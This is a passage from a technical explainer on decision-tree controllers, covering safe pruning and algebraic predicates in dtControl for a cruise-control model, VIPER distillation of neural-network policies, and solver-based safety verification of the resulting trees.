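*SOS* doesn't give a cause, but the small tree for two cars at speed 10 suggests one. Its second round of pruning removes the options to hold speed or accelerate at every distance. If something similar happens in a part of the full tree that Ego needs to catch up with Front, Ego falls behind and cannot return, however well Stratego learns, because it can only choose among the remaining actions. Ego either can catch up or can't, which would explain why the results stay near 14,000 after the jump instead of getting steadily worse. The average distance also fits this explanation.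 If the sums cover 100 seconds, as in UPPAAL's example, it rises from about 42 to about 140, close to the 138 of a car that picks its safe actions at random.

Every tree in the table is equally safe, so the safety proof doesn't reveal the jump. An engineer who changes k or p has to simulate the new tree to find out how it drives. The best choice of k and p isn't always obvious. The tree with k = 90 and one round of pruning has 1,323 nodes and a summed distance of 3,741, which is 74 more nodes but 11% less distance than the tree with k = 10 and two rounds.

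Small differences between the cells mean little, because Stratego learns anew for every setting. For the model without the Euler method, *SOS* reports 2,899 nodes in one place and 2,977 in another for a tree that should be the same in both. In the two-room flat, a tree with k = 50 surprisingly performed slightly better than the full one, with a cost of 1,989 instead of 2,096. Ashok and colleagues conjecture that Stratego learns faster when it has fewer actions to try. That is plausible, but a difference of 5% could also be due to chance variation between learning runs.

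### What the guarantee rests on

The retention proof shows that the tree does only what the original controller could have done, but not that the original is safe. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later tool from the UPPAAL family, which computes permissive controllers for systems whose motion is too complicated for an exact search, such as a ball that a player must keep bouncing. The tool divides the states into small boxes, simulates what happens from a few points in each box, and treats the results as the only possible outcomes. If the simulations miss an outcome, the controller may be unsafe even before it is turned into a tree. The tool then merges neighbouring boxes with the same allowed actions and builds a tree from the larger boxes. For the ball, merging reduces 1,430,000 boxes to 2,972.

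This conversion removes no actions, so the tree copies the original controller even more faithfully than a pruned tree does. But the simulations may have missed a rare bounce, in which case the original controller and the tree are unsafe in the same states. Brorholt and colleagues therefore test their controllers statistically. In 10,000 simulated runs under the compact controller, the ball never stopped bouncing, which gives 99% confidence that the probability of failure in a two-minute run is below about 0.05%. A controller from Tiga comes with a proof, so its probability of failure is exactly zero within the model.

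The proof also assumes that the program trained the tree on every state. Suppose someone left out the lines for distances 16 to 21 with both cars at speed 10. In the remaining lines for those speeds, Ego must brake at 15 and may hold at 22, so the program would put the threshold halfway between them, at 18.5. The tree would then allow holding at 19, where C forbids it. All its leaves would still satisfy the pure-action rule for the states in the training data, because those states would not include the one with distance 19.

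Finally, the tree has to drive the same system for which Tiga computed the controller. Suppose an engineer installs the tree unchanged in a car that decides every two seconds instead of every second. With both cars at 10 and a distance of 22, the tree allows Ego to hold its speed. If Front brakes for those two seconds, Ego ends up 4 faster than Front, and the distance falls to 18. If both cars then brake down to −6, Ego gains another 28 on Front, so they collide. The tree still gives only actions that C allows, but C was proved safe for a car that can react after one second. The proof also doesn't cover a Front that brakes harder or a distance sensor with an error.

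If these conditions hold, nobody has to check the pruned tree again, which is the main practical advantage of the pure-action rule over other ways of shrinking a tree. Ashok and colleagues point out that one could also learn a smaller, inexact tree and test its safety with a model checker, a program that examines all possible runs. Each such tree needs its own verification and may turn out to be unsafe.

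### Goals that a smaller tree can lose

Removing some of the allowed actions, which *dtControl 2.0* calls determinization, always preserves safety as long as each state keeps at least one. However, it can break a guarantee that something will eventually happen.

Suppose Front always drives at 10. Ego starts 150 m behind, also at 10, and must eventually come within 50 m of Front. A permissive controller for this goal may allow Ego both to hold its speed and to accelerate, because Ego can still reach Front after either action. If the tree keeps only the option to hold speed, Ego stays 150 m behind forever, even though the original controller allowed each of its decisions. Ashok and colleagues describe the same problem for a state in which one action leads onwards and another leads back to the same state.

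The retention proof is still valid in this example, since the tree's run is also a run of the original controller. But the original already had a run in which Ego holds its speed forever. It guaranteed only that Ego *could* always still arrive. Safety is a stronger guarantee, because a safe controller keeps the distance above 5 in every run. Nilsson and colleagues also require the car to eventually settle at the driver's chosen gap, and this requirement is at the same risk, since a pruned tree could keep the minimum distance and never settle.

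*dtControl 2.0* proposes to solve this when computing the original controller, by allowing only actions that bring the system closer to its goal. In the example, the controller would then not allow Ego to hold its speed at 150 m. Every run of the original would reach the goal, and so would every run of the tree, by the same proof as for safety.

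## Trees of eleven nodes and of three: which one explains the controller

The exact tree for the permissive cruise controller keeps the original controller's safety, but it has 987 nodes, too many for a person to turn into a rule. In *dtControl 2.0*, Ashok and colleagues compare it with two much smaller trees for the same task that are also safe.

| Nodes | Kind of question | Allowed actions | How Ego can drive |
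|---|---|---|---|
| 987 | one variable against a constant | all that the original allows | in any safe way |
| 3 | one variable against a constant | one per state | slows to its lowest speed and stays there |
| 11 | formulas in speeds and distance | all that the original allows | in any safe way |

The tree of three nodes is small because the program removed actions, and the tree of eleven because it asks better questions.

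### Stopping as soon as the states agree

The three-node tree comes from safe early stopping. This method stops splitting a group of states once they all share at least one allowed action, even if their full sets of allowed actions differ. The leaf then allows only that shared action or, in a variant, all the shared actions. Every action in such a leaf is pure, so the retention proof applies. Safe pruning rarely reaches the questions near the top of a finished tree, whereas early stopping never builds the large tree.

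Here are six states in which Front drives at 10 and the lowest speed is −6.

| | d = 15 | d = 30 | d = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego at −6 | hold, accelerate | hold, accelerate | hold, accelerate |
| Ego at 10 | brake | brake, hold | all three |

An exact tree can start with e ≤ 2, which turns the upper row into a leaf. The lower row then needs two more questions, for a total of seven nodes. With early stopping, the lower row is already a leaf because all three of its states allow braking, so the tree has only three nodes.

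The program also has to recognise e ≤ 2 as a good question. Ordinary entropy gives it a score of 0.79, because the lower row contains three different sets of actions, and ignores the fact that all three sets include braking. *dtControl 2.0* therefore introduces multi-label entropy. If p(a) is the share of states in a group that allow action a, then

H = 0 if p(a) = 1 for some action a, and otherwise H = −Σ p(a) · log₂ p(a).

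By this measure, the question e ≤ 2 scores 0, the best possible value. The question d ≤ 22 scores 0.5 because it puts two states with no action in common on one side (H = 1.5) and four states that all allow holding on the other (H = 0).

The older method, MaxFreq, which Ashok and colleagues introduced in *dtControl*, assigns each state its most common allowed action in the group before scoring any question. In the example, five of the six states allow holding, so MaxFreq assigns holding to those five and braking to the sixth, which has no other option. After this choice, d ≤ 22 looks better than e ≤ 2 (0.33 against 0.46), and the tree ends up with five nodes instead of three. The new measure avoids this by choosing actions only after the split. On a helicopter model, it reduced the tree from 221 nodes to 123.

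On the full cruise table both methods arrive at the same three nodes:

```
Is Ego at its lowest speed?
├─ yes: hold
└─ no:  brake
```

The tree needs a decision node only because a car at its lowest speed cannot brake any further. In a model with a lowest speed of −6, Ego starts at 10, stops after five seconds, and from eight seconds onward reverses at a constant 6. This is safe but useless as cruise control. The method allows it because the program looks for a tree with few nodes and safe actions, and doesn't measure how well the car drives.

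Other ways of removing actions don't necessarily give a smaller tree. *dtControl* also reports a tree built after choosing the smallest control input in every state, and it has 563 nodes. If "smallest" means the acceleration closest to zero, Ego holds its speed whenever that is safe and otherwise brakes. It never accelerates, because holding speed is safe wherever accelerating is.

### One slanted line or seventeen straight ones

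A tree can keep all the allowed actions and still be small only if it uses a different kind of question. The 987-node tree uses axis-aligned questions, which compare one variable with a constant. They are called axis-aligned because, if each variable is drawn as an axis, each question cuts the space at a right angle to one of the axes.

Suppose both cars drive at the same speed v. At v = 10, holding is safe above a distance of 21 and accelerating above 39. The same calculation for other speeds gives two simple rules:

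- holding is safe if d > v + 11, and
- accelerating is safe if d > 2v + 19.

Ego can both brake and accelerate at nine speeds (−4, −2, 0 and so on up to 12). In a chart of speed against distance, the rule for holding is a slanted line, which an axis-aligned tree has to copy as a staircase. Each of the nine speeds has its own distance threshold, so the tree needs nine different questions about distance. It also needs eight questions about speed, one for each pair of neighbouring speeds, because at some distance holding is safe at the lower speed but not at the higher one, and only a question about speed can separate those two states. The smallest tree for this rule therefore has 17 questions and 35 nodes.

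A linear question compares a weighted sum of variables with a constant. One such question, d − v ≤ 11, replaces all 17.

Linear questions shrink the full tree only modestly. In *dtControl*, the best of three methods for finding them reduced the cruise tree from 987 nodes to 747. The rule is a straight line only when the two cars drive at equal speeds. If Front drives at 4, holding is safe at distances above 15 when Ego also drives at 4, above 43 when Ego drives at 8, and above 79 when Ego drives at 12. The threshold rises by 28 and then by 36, so it follows a curve, and a tree with straight cuts must approximate it piece by piece.

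### From the equation of motion to a question

An algebraic question may contain any formula. *dtControl 2.0* derives the formula for the cruise controller from the equation for the distance and the worst-case test behind the thresholds 21 and 39. In that test, Front brakes from now on, while Ego takes the action for one second and then brakes too. Here is the calculation for accelerating at any pair of speeds, with a lowest speed of −6 and a minimum distance of 5.

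1. **The first second.** Ego accelerates at 2 and Front at −2. After that second the distance is d − (e − f) − 2. Ego now drives at e + 2 and Front at f − 2, so Ego is faster by r = e − f + 4.
2. **Both cars brake.** Front needs t_f = (f + 4)/2 seconds to get from f − 2 to −6. The two accelerations are equal, so the speed difference stays at r and the gap shrinks by r · t_f.
3. **Only Ego still brakes.** Front stays at −6, and Ego needs another r/2 seconds to lose its extra speed. Its average surplus during that time is r/2, so the gap shrinks by r²/4.

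Accelerating is therefore safe if

d − (e − f) − 2 − r · t_f − r²/4 > 5.

Replacing r and t_f and collecting the terms gives

d > 19 + 5e − 3f + (e² − f²)/4.

If Ego holds its speed in the first second, the gap shrinks by 1 less in that second and r is only e − f + 2. The same steps then lead to

d > 11 + 4e − 3f + (e² − f²)/4.

When e = f = v, the squares cancel and the formulas reduce to the two straight-line rules. When r is negative, Ego is the slower car, so the gap grows. The formulas then give a threshold below 5, and the gap exceeds it in every state of the safe set.

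The user has to supply such formulas but may leave some numbers open, either by listing candidate values or by letting the program fit them to the table. The program then treats each formula as one more candidate question and scores it like the others. It can also show the scores while the user builds the tree by hand, one question at a time.

### The eleven nodes as a driver's rule

The tree first tests whether accelerating is safe and, if it isn't, whether holding speed is. The remaining tests deal with Ego's speed limits, since Ego cannot accelerate at its highest speed or brake at its lowest.

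```
Is accelerating safe?
├─ yes: Is Ego at its highest speed?
│       ├─ yes: brake or hold
│       └─ no:  Is Ego at its lowest speed?
│               ├─ yes: hold or accelerate
│               └─ no:  brake, hold or accelerate
└─ no:  Is holding safe?
        ├─ yes: Is Ego at its lowest speed?
        │       ├─ yes: hold
        │       └─ no:  brake or hold
        └─ no:  brake
```

A driving instructor could put it this way: "Imagine that the car ahead starts braking now and keeps braking. If you could speed up for one more second, then brake, and still keep your distance, do what you like. If you would keep your distance only by holding your speed for that second, don't speed up. If even holding your speed would bring you too close, brake."

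This rule makes the controller's assumptions visible, which a list of thresholds does not. It assumes both cars brake equally well, so a reader can ask what happens if the car ahead has better brakes. The 987-node tree depends on the same assumption, but there it is expressed only through the values of hundreds of constants.

The rule also leaves the choice among safe actions open. *Algebraically explainable controllers* (Jüngermann, Křetínský and Weininger, 2023) describes two uses for this. A human could drive while the tree blocks only the unsafe actions, as an emergency braking system would. Or the car could always take the largest safe acceleration, which keeps it close to Front. With the two formulas above, this second controller needs only seven nodes: three questions (is accelerating safe, is Ego at its highest speed, is holding safe) and four leaves. A tree with one action per state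 can therefore be small and drive sensibly, if someone chooses the actions with driving in mind.

### A bug that a perfect copy preserves

In *dtControl*, Ashok and colleagues report that a small tree for the cruise controller made Ego brake when Front was far away. This was unintended and led them to a bug in the model.

They don't say what the bug was, but Jüngermann and colleagues describe a flaw with the same symptom, and it is very probably the same one. In the older model, the cars' speeds range from −10 to 20 and the sensor reaches 200 m. When Front drives out of range, the model lets a new car appear at the edge of the range with a speed unrelated to the old one's. Front can be 190 m away and driving at 20, disappear, and be replaced moments later by a car reversing towards Ego at 10.

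The braking formula shows why Ego must slow down in advance. If Ego drives at 20 and the new car at −10, the gap shrinks by 30²/4 = 225 m even if Ego brakes at once, so Ego needs a distance of more than 230 m. At 200 m, Ego is only sure to stop in time if it drives at 16 or less. A safe controller therefore allows full speed when Front is 150 m ahead but must slow Ego down as Front approaches the edge of the sensor's range. Jüngermann and colleagues repaired the model in two ways. One version raises the lowest speed to −6 and has a range of 250 m, and the other keeps −10 and extends the range to 300 m. In both, the range exceeds the distance Ego needs (174 m and 230 m respectively).

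Comparing the tree with the original controller could not have revealed this error, because the table also brakes near 200 m and a tree that matches it in every state will do the same. A safety proof would not have revealed it either, since the property holds and the unnecessary braking only adds caution. Somebody had to read the rule and notice that it made no sense for a car.

The tree has to be permissive to reveal a fault in the model, because one has to know that the controller *forbids* holding when Front is far away. The three-node tree brakes everywhere, so its behaviour at 190 m shows only that braking is allowed there. *dtControl* credits the discovery to "a controller with very few nodes", and the only cruise tree of that size in its results has three nodes. *dtControl 2.0* credits the eleven-node tree, which is the more plausible account.

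However, the published eleven-node tree cannot come from the faulty model, because none of its nodes tests for the edge of the sensor's range. Its speed limits are −6 and 14, and at those speeds a new car at 200 m is harmless because Ego needs only 105 m. Jüngermann and colleagues give the older table's speed limits as −10 and 20. The tree that exposed the bug and the tree in the appendix of *dtControl 2.0* therefore probably describe different versions of the model.

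An engineer can still learn something from a tree with a single action per state. *dtControl* describes a building with ten rooms and heaters in two of them. After determinization, the tree has only three questions, all about the temperatures of two rooms. Two temperature sensors are therefore enough, where the original controller used ten. The three-node cruise tree similarly shows that constant braking is always enough to stay safe. Such trees show what is sufficient, but an engineer who wants to know why Ego must not accelerate at a certain distance needs a tree that has kept all the safe actions.

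### Finding the formulas by machine

According to Jüngermann and colleagues, *SOS* built a tree of 25 nodes by hand, and a student at the Technical University of Munich manually reduced it to eleven in a bachelor's thesis. Jüngermann and colleagues wanted a program to find the same eleven-node tree.

Jüngermann, Křetínský and Weininger first tried to generate the formulas from general physics, as described in the preprint of *Algebraically Explainable Controllers* (2022). Their program started from the textbook equations v = at and d = ½at² + vt and from nine quantities, such as the two speeds and the length of a time step. In each round it added and subtracted quantities of the same kind and inserted the results into the equations. One round produced 3,604 formulas, and they estimated that a second would produce about 10¹⁸, but the formula for accelerating takes seven rounds.

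A better search would need a way to identify promising intermediate formulas, and the table doesn't provide one. For example, the distance that Ego covers while braking separates safe from unsafe states badly on its own and becomes useful only in combination with the other terms. A correct formula can also be meaningless. The difference between the cars' accelerations in the first second is −2 − 2 = −4, but the program could equally well produce −4 as the sum of two full brakings, −2 + (−2), which describes nothing that happens on the road. Jüngermann and colleagues conclude that either a person has to steer the search or the program needs more information about the model.

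Their second method starts from the table and works as follows:

1. **Add columns.** Besides e, f and d, each state gets their squares and products, nine values in all. A weighted sum of these nine values is a quadratic formula in the original three.
2. **Separate the states.** A support vector machine, a standard learning method, looks for the weighted sum that divides two groups of states with the widest possible margin. One group contains the states with a particular set of allowed actions, and the other contains the rest.
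3. **Simplify.** The program removes variables that make no difference, then tries to set each remaining weight to zero, and finally rounds what is left. It accepts a simplification only if every state stays on the correct side.

The simplification matters a great deal. Before it, a question for the cruise controller could have 25 terms with six decimal places each, partly because the table contains four additional variables that have no influence on the decision. Afterwards, one of the questions was

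d − 5e + 3f − e²/4 + f²/4 − 19.5 ≤ 0.

This is the formula for accelerating, with 19.5 in place of 19. The distances in the table are whole numbers, so both values give the same result for every row, and the program places the boundary halfway between 19 and 20. The published version has a plus sign before 19.5, which must be a misprint, because Ego could then accelerate at any distance when both cars are standing still.

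The program in *dtControl 2.0* that fits open numbers had failed at this task. It uses least squares, which weights every state equally, although only the states near the boundary determine where it lies.

With the new questions the tree had 37 nodes, still more than the handmade one, because ordinary entropy favoured questions that sort most states well but split a small group across both branches. The program then has to separate that small group twice. Jüngermann and colleagues replaced it with min-label entropy, which scores a question by the set of actions that it isolates best:

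H* = min over B of Σᵢ wᵢ · K(pᵢ(B)), with K(p) = −p · log₂ p.

Here wᵢ is the share of states that go to branch i, and pᵢ(B) is the share of states in that branch whose set of allowed actions is B. A question that completely isolates one set scores 0. Scoring questions this way reduced the tree to 25 nodes.

The last step gave simple questions priority. The program divides each formula's score by 0.1, so a formula is chosen over a simple question only if it is ten times as good or separates one set perfectly. The tree now checks the speed limits first and uses the formulas afterwards. For the repaired model with a range of 250 m, it has 11 nodes, compared with 869 for the tree with axis-aligned questions and 369 for the one with linear questions. For the model with a range of 300 m, it has 13.

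Jüngermann and colleagues developed these techniques mainly on the cruise model, so success on that model is weak evidence that they work in general. The team also tested them on other systems, for a total of 28 case studies. In 25 of them the new trees were no larger than the best trees with linear questions, and in 8 they were less than half the size. The low priority for formulas helped in only two models besides cruise control.

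### Small is not the same as understandable

Jüngermann and colleagues calculate that a tree for the permissive cruise controller needs at least nine nodes, because the table contains five different sets of actions and each needs its own leaf. Their eleven-node tree has two leaves that allow braking or holding speed, one for when Ego has reached its top speed and one for when accelerating would be dangerous. Merging them would save two nodes but hide why accelerating is ruled out, so they prefer the larger tree.

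Jüngermann and colleagues' tree for the ten-room building has the opposite problem. It has 49 nodes, the fewest possible for a tree that keeps all the allowed actions, but some of its questions contain up to 35 terms, and they say it is not particularly explainable. For some systems, no choice of questions would make the tree small. Any exact tree for the permissive helicopter controller has at least 475 nodes.

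Even the short cruise formula explains little by itself. Someone who reads "d − 5e + 3f − e²/4 + f²/4 ≤ 19.5" can calculate with it but would hardly guess that it describes two cars braking to their lowest speed. The 5 in front of e, for example, combines 1 from the first second with 4 from the braking that follows. The derivation explains this, but a person who knows the physics still has to supply it. Jüngermann and colleagues aim to justify the coefficients automatically but have not yet done so.

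An engineer who already has the formula could use it alone as a controller, and a theorem prover could check it directly, as the study with KeYmaera X does for a similar pair of conditions. The table is still useful because people make mistakes with formulas, and it can reveal them. In the handwritten formula that Jüngermann and colleagues print, one of the areas that make up the lost distance is twice as large as it should be, so the formula requires 2 m more than is physically necessary. They mention that the learned formula has a different constant but don't explain why. When the program compares a formula with every line of the table, a mismatch points to an error in one or the other. The cruise example contained errors of both kinds.

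Newer tools make the trade-off between size and quality explicit. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) presents dtPAYNT, a program for Markov decision processes, which are models in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. dtPAYNT searches among many controllers for one that a small tree can express, rather than copying a given controller. The search doesn't always produce a smaller tree. On two of the test models, it found an optimal controller, but the tree had more questions than dtControl's copy of a given controller. In the same comparison, removing states that the controller never reaches made dtControl's trees five to ten times smaller in some cases.

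*dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set how much quality the tree may lose, then builds a smaller tree that is guaranteed to stay within that limit. The safety property allows no such tolerance. The paper reports trees orders of magnitude smaller than before. A limit on the following distance would have ruled out the three-node cruise tree.

*dtControl*, *dtControl 2.0* and *Algebraically explainable controllers* count nodes and, in some cases, terms, but they don't test whether people understand the trees. Their evidence for readability consists of individual successes: the bug in the cruise model, the two temperature sensors, and an insight from manufacturing that Ashok and colleagues know of from private communication. The readers in all of these cases were specialists, and those in the cruise example had worked on the controller themselves. To test understanding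 directly, researchers could plant an error in both the 987-node tree and the 11-node tree, give each tree to different engineers who had never seen the model, and record who finds the error and how long it takes.

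## Trees that imitate a neural network's driving

Unlike the cruise controller's table, a neural network trained to drive usually has no safety proof that could carry over to a tree. Researchers still turn such networks into trees, mainly because a program can check a small tree far more easily than a network, so they can prove safety for the tree directly.

One could also train a tree directly, without a network. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) tried an older method of this kind on cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. After 200,000 practice runs, the tree's reward was 104.3 out of 200. Their own algorithm, VIPER, reaches 200 by distillation, training a network first and then a tree to imitate it. They build on earlier work suggesting that networks outperform simpler models mostly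 because they are easier to train, and less because they can express more. If so, a small tree can often express what a network has learned, even where training the tree directly fails.

### Letting the tree drive

The obvious way to distil a network into a tree is to train the tree on states and actions recorded while the network drives, but these recordings contain only states that the network reaches. If the network always keeps Ego about 25 m behind Front, for example, the tree learns almost nothing about distances of 10 m. If the tree then brakes a second too late, Ego ends up closer to Front than it ever was under the network. The tree's next action depends on whichever leaf this unfamiliar state falls into, so a second mistake is more likely than the first was.

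DAGGER, an algorithm from 2011, avoids this by collecting states while the imitator drives. VIPER uses the same loop and adds weights in step 3:

1. Record a number of runs. The network drives in the first round, and the most recent tree drives in all later rounds.
2. For every state in these runs, compute the action that the network would take there. Add the state and the action to a collection that also keeps everything from earlier rounds.
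3. Draw a training set from the collection at random, choosing states more often if a wrong action there would cost more.
4. Train a new tree on this set with CART, the algorithm that *SOS* also uses.
5. After the last round, test all the trees and keep the best one.

*Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Paleja, Niu and colleagues, 2022) shows that a tree's performance can depend heavily on whether the network or the tree drives while training data is collected. On a task that involved steering a car along a curving lane, a tree trained only on the network's own driving had 256 leaves and scored −359. A tree trained with DAGGER had 16 leaves and scored 395, against 478 for the network. DAGGER brought no improvement on an easier task with a single lane of traffic on a ring road.

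### What a mistake costs

The weight in step 3 comes from two quantities. V(s) is the total reward still to come if the network drives from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the total if the car takes action a now and the network drives afterwards. The weight of a state is the loss from its worst action:

w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a).

Suppose Ego earns a reward of 1 for every second the distance stays above 5, the run ends when the distance falls to 5 or less, and 60 seconds remain. Front picks each of its actions with equal probability. If both cars drive at 10 with a distance of 100, no single action makes a difference and the weight is practically 0. At a distance of 6, accelerating brings the distance down to 5 or less within a second unless Front accelerates too, so Ego loses all the remaining reward in two cases out of three. If the network would have braked and stayed safe, the weight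 is at least 40. VIPER therefore draws this state at least 40 times as often as a state with a weight of 1, and a tree that gets it wrong makes many errors on the training set.

DAGGER counts all mistakes equally, so its trees grow larger to avoid mistakes that would do no harm. When Bastani and colleagues tested both methods on the video game Pong, using the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score and DAGGER needed 7,967. For a score one point lower, VIPER needed 127 and DAGGER needed 3,459. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees still fall short of the best trade-off between size and reward. They can also become too large to read. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and earned slightly less reward than the network. *MSVIPER* (Roth, Liang and colleagues,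 2022) adapts VIPER to robot navigation and adds ways to modify the finished tree.

If a network outputs only a probability for each action and no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithm of that probability instead. The weight is then large where the network gives some action a very small probability. A large weight therefore indicates danger only if the network has learned to recognise the danger.

Bastani and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much reward an imitator can lose with such weights. This limit is tighter than DAGGER's if the imitator makes few mistakes in critical states. But the proof assumes that the training problem is convex, which roughly means that it has no misleading local optima. Although VIPER follows the same method, learning a tree is not a convex problem, so the limit is not guaranteed for its trees. Even if the guarantee applied, it would cover average reward,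 not the worst run.

### Agreement of 99% and a reward of zero

A simple measure of a copy's quality is the share of visited states in which it chooses the same action as the original. Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which this measure ranks the worse of two policies higher. With numbers filled in, the example is a corridor with cells from −99 to 99, where the player starts at 0. A door in cell −98 leads to a prize of 300, and the cell at the far right holds a slightly smaller prize. Under the best policy, the player walks left to the door and goes through it.

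A policy that always walks left agrees with the best policy in 99 of the 100 cells it visits, but it walks past the door and earns no reward. Always walking right earns a reward of more than 299, even though it matches the best policy in just the last of the 100 cells visited.

In cruise control, one wrong decision at the edge of the safe set can make a run unsafe, even if the tree matches the network in the other 99 decisions. Suppose both cars drive at 10 with a distance of 6, and the tree holds its speed where the network brakes. If Front brakes during that second, the distance falls to 5.

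VIPER's weights make this error unlikely, because the penalty is large and immediate. They do much less to prevent errors that are dangerous only when Front behaves unusually. When both cars drive at 10 with a distance of 39, accelerating is unsafe by the smallest possible margin. If Ego accelerates for one second and brakes from then on, the distance reaches 5 only if Front brakes for eight seconds in a row and then stays at its lowest speed of −6 for two more. If Front chooses its actions at random, the probability of this is (1/3)⁸ · (1/2)², or about 1 in 26,000. The danger adds only about 0.002 to the state's weight, compared with at least 40 at a distance of 6, so it has almost no influence on the tree. It would have had little influence on the network's training either, so a perfect copy of the network might accelerate there too.

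Test drives have the same weakness. After fifty perfect runs, a common number in the experiments of Bastani and colleagues, the probability of failure could still be as high as about 6% per run (at 95% confidence). The runs also provide no evidence about a Front that behaves differently from the one in the test.

### Using a solver to search for a crash

To cover every possible Front, one can write the tree, the cars' motion and a crash as a single logical formula and have a program search for numbers that satisfy it. For a cruise tree with one action per leaf and K control periods, the formula contains these conditions for each step t:

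- e₀ = f₀ = 10 and d₀ > 5 at the start,
- aₜ is the acceleration in the leaf to which eₜ, fₜ and dₜ lead,
- bₜ, Front's acceleration, is −2, 0 or 2,
- eₜ₊₁ = eₜ + aₜ and fₜ₊₁ = fₜ + bₜ,
- dₜ₊₁ = dₜ + fₜ − eₜ + (bₜ − aₜ)/2, and
- dₜ ≤ 5 for at least one t from 1 to K.

The speed limits add a few more cases. If the solver finds such numbers, they describe a complete crash, including the starting distance and everything Front did, which Bastani and colleagues call a counterexample. If the solver proves that no such numbers exist, the tree is safe for K seconds from all these starting states, including those with fractional distances. The formula doesn't assign probabilities to Front's actions, so a sequence with a probability of 1 in 26,000 counts as much as any other. The formula covers only the moments of decision, so checking the time between them requires other methods.

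This works well for trees because each leaf stands for a simple region of states with one fixed action, so all the conditions are weighted sums compared with constants. In the usual kind of neural network, every neuron adds another case distinction. Bastani and colleagues compared the two on a smaller question, robustness, which is how much the numbers in a state can change before the chosen action changes. Computing this for the 769-node Pong tree took less than three seconds per state. For a network, the specialised program Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Robustness alone doesn't make a controller safe, since a cruise controller that always accelerates is perfectly robust but unsafe.

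Bastani and colleagues could not prove that the Pong tree never loses because they had no model of the game's motion, so they built a simplified Pong in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle guards the fourth side. VIPER's tree for this game had 31 nodes and played perfectly in 50 test runs, but the solver Z3 found a case in which it loses. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. The network did not lose from that starting state, so the tree had an error that the network lacked, though Bastani and colleagues add that the network may have had other errors that nobody could find. After they made a small repair to the tree, Z3 proved in under five seconds that no counterexample remained.

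That proof covers games of any length, although the formula describes only 40 steps. The field is 20 units high and the ball moves at least one unit up or down per step, so it needs at most 40 steps to come down and return. Bastani and colleagues show that a ball starting in the upper half always gets back there within that time. The same argument then applies again, for as long as the game lasts. A tree with 16 leaves allows up to 16⁴⁰ (about 10⁴⁸) sequences of leaves in 40 steps, but the solver rules out most of them in large groups.

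### A proof for ten steps

Cart-pole was harder because the cart had to move right while balancing the pole, and Bastani and colleagues had no similar argument that restarts after a fixed time, so they checked only the first ten steps. The solver also cannot easily handle the pole's true equations of motion, so they used linear ones, which are accurate while the pole is nearly upright. Within these limits, Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that a tree with one question and two leaves keeps the pole up from any starting state in which all four variables lie within 0.05 of zero.

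A check limited to a fixed number of steps can miss an error in a cruise controller. Suppose a tree is correct except that, when both cars drive at a velocity of 10, it allows Ego to accelerate at distances above 38 instead of above 39. Ego starts at a distance of 39, accelerates for one second and then brakes, while Front brakes throughout until its velocity reaches −6.

| Seconds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
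|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 39 | 37 | 33 | 25 | 17 | 9 | 6 | 5 |

When both cars start at 10, a nine-step check misses the error that a ten-step check finds. If the same error occurs after a few seconds of normal following, even ten steps are too few. An engineer who relies on a bounded check therefore has to explain why the number of steps is enough, as Bastani and colleagues did for Pong but not for cart-pole.

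They then tried to prove a stronger property for cart-pole, stability, which means that the pole returns to upright after a small push. This time the cart did not have to travel. The tree again had a perfect reward, but neither it nor the network was stable. The reward only required that the pole not fall, so training had not favoured a stable controller.

Bastani and colleagues solved this by replacing the network with a controller that is stable near the upright position, computed from the equations of motion by a standard control engineering method. They extracted from this controller a three-node tree whose leaves contain linear formulas instead of fixed actions. They proved the tree stable for all states within 0.03 of the upright position, using a polynomial approximation of the equations that is more accurate than the linear one. The controller's stability gave the tree a good chance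 of being stable too, but didn't guarantee it.

### An overtaking car that keeps its distance

Schmidt, Kontes and colleagues (2021) applied this approach to driving in *Can you trust your autonomous car?* Fraunhofer IIS, the German research institute behind the method, calls it SafeVIPER in *AI framework for autonomous systems*. The car has to overtake several vehicles, for example on a motorway, and the controller has to find the best moment to change lanes. A vehicle ahead may also pull out to overtake.

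SafeVIPER changes each of the three stages. In the first, the network's training requires it to keep a safety distance. A network that loses reward only in a collision learns nothing from a near miss, because passing with half a metre to spare earns as much reward as passing with ten. With a safety distance, the network loses reward while it still has room to correct the mistake. Training of this kind usually limits violations only on average over many runs, so it does not by itself guarantee safety. SafeDQN, another method from the institute, addresses the same problem with two networks, one that estimates the benefit of each action and another that estimates its risk.

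The second stage extracts the tree using VIPER, with three additions meant to make the tree safer. The third stage gives a solver one formula that describes the tree, the motion of the vehicles and an accident. If no values satisfy the formula, the tree causes no accident in the model.

Schmidt and colleagues report that the tree was safer than the network from which they extracted it, even though they had trained the network for safety. The opposite happened in the simplified Pong. The tree can be safer because the extraction can favour cautious actions and VIPER's last step picks the best of many trees. The two results show that a tree can be either safer or less safe than its network, so its safety can't be inferred from the network's.

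The proof applies to linearized dynamics, as in cart-pole. A car that drives at speed v and points at an angle θ to its lane moves sideways at v · sin θ. At constant speed, a linear model can replace this with v · θ, which is off by about 0.1% at 5 degrees and 2% at 20 degrees. It may also ignore the drop in the car's speed along the lane, which is 6% at 20 degrees. The linear model is therefore close for a gentle lane change, but may not be for an emergency swerve. Extending the proof to the true equations would require a limit on these errors, included in the formula. The two-car cruise model doesn't have this problem, because its equations from one second to the next are already linear.

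### Trees with a formula in each leaf

Paleja and colleagues returned in 2022 to the idea of training a tree without a network to imitate. The usual way of training networks is to change each number a little in the direction that improves the result. This fails for an ordinary tree, because a small shift of a threshold usually changes no action at all and so gives no direction. Earlier researchers therefore used soft questions. Instead of sending a state to one branch, a soft question gives the "yes" branch the share

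y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w · x − b))),

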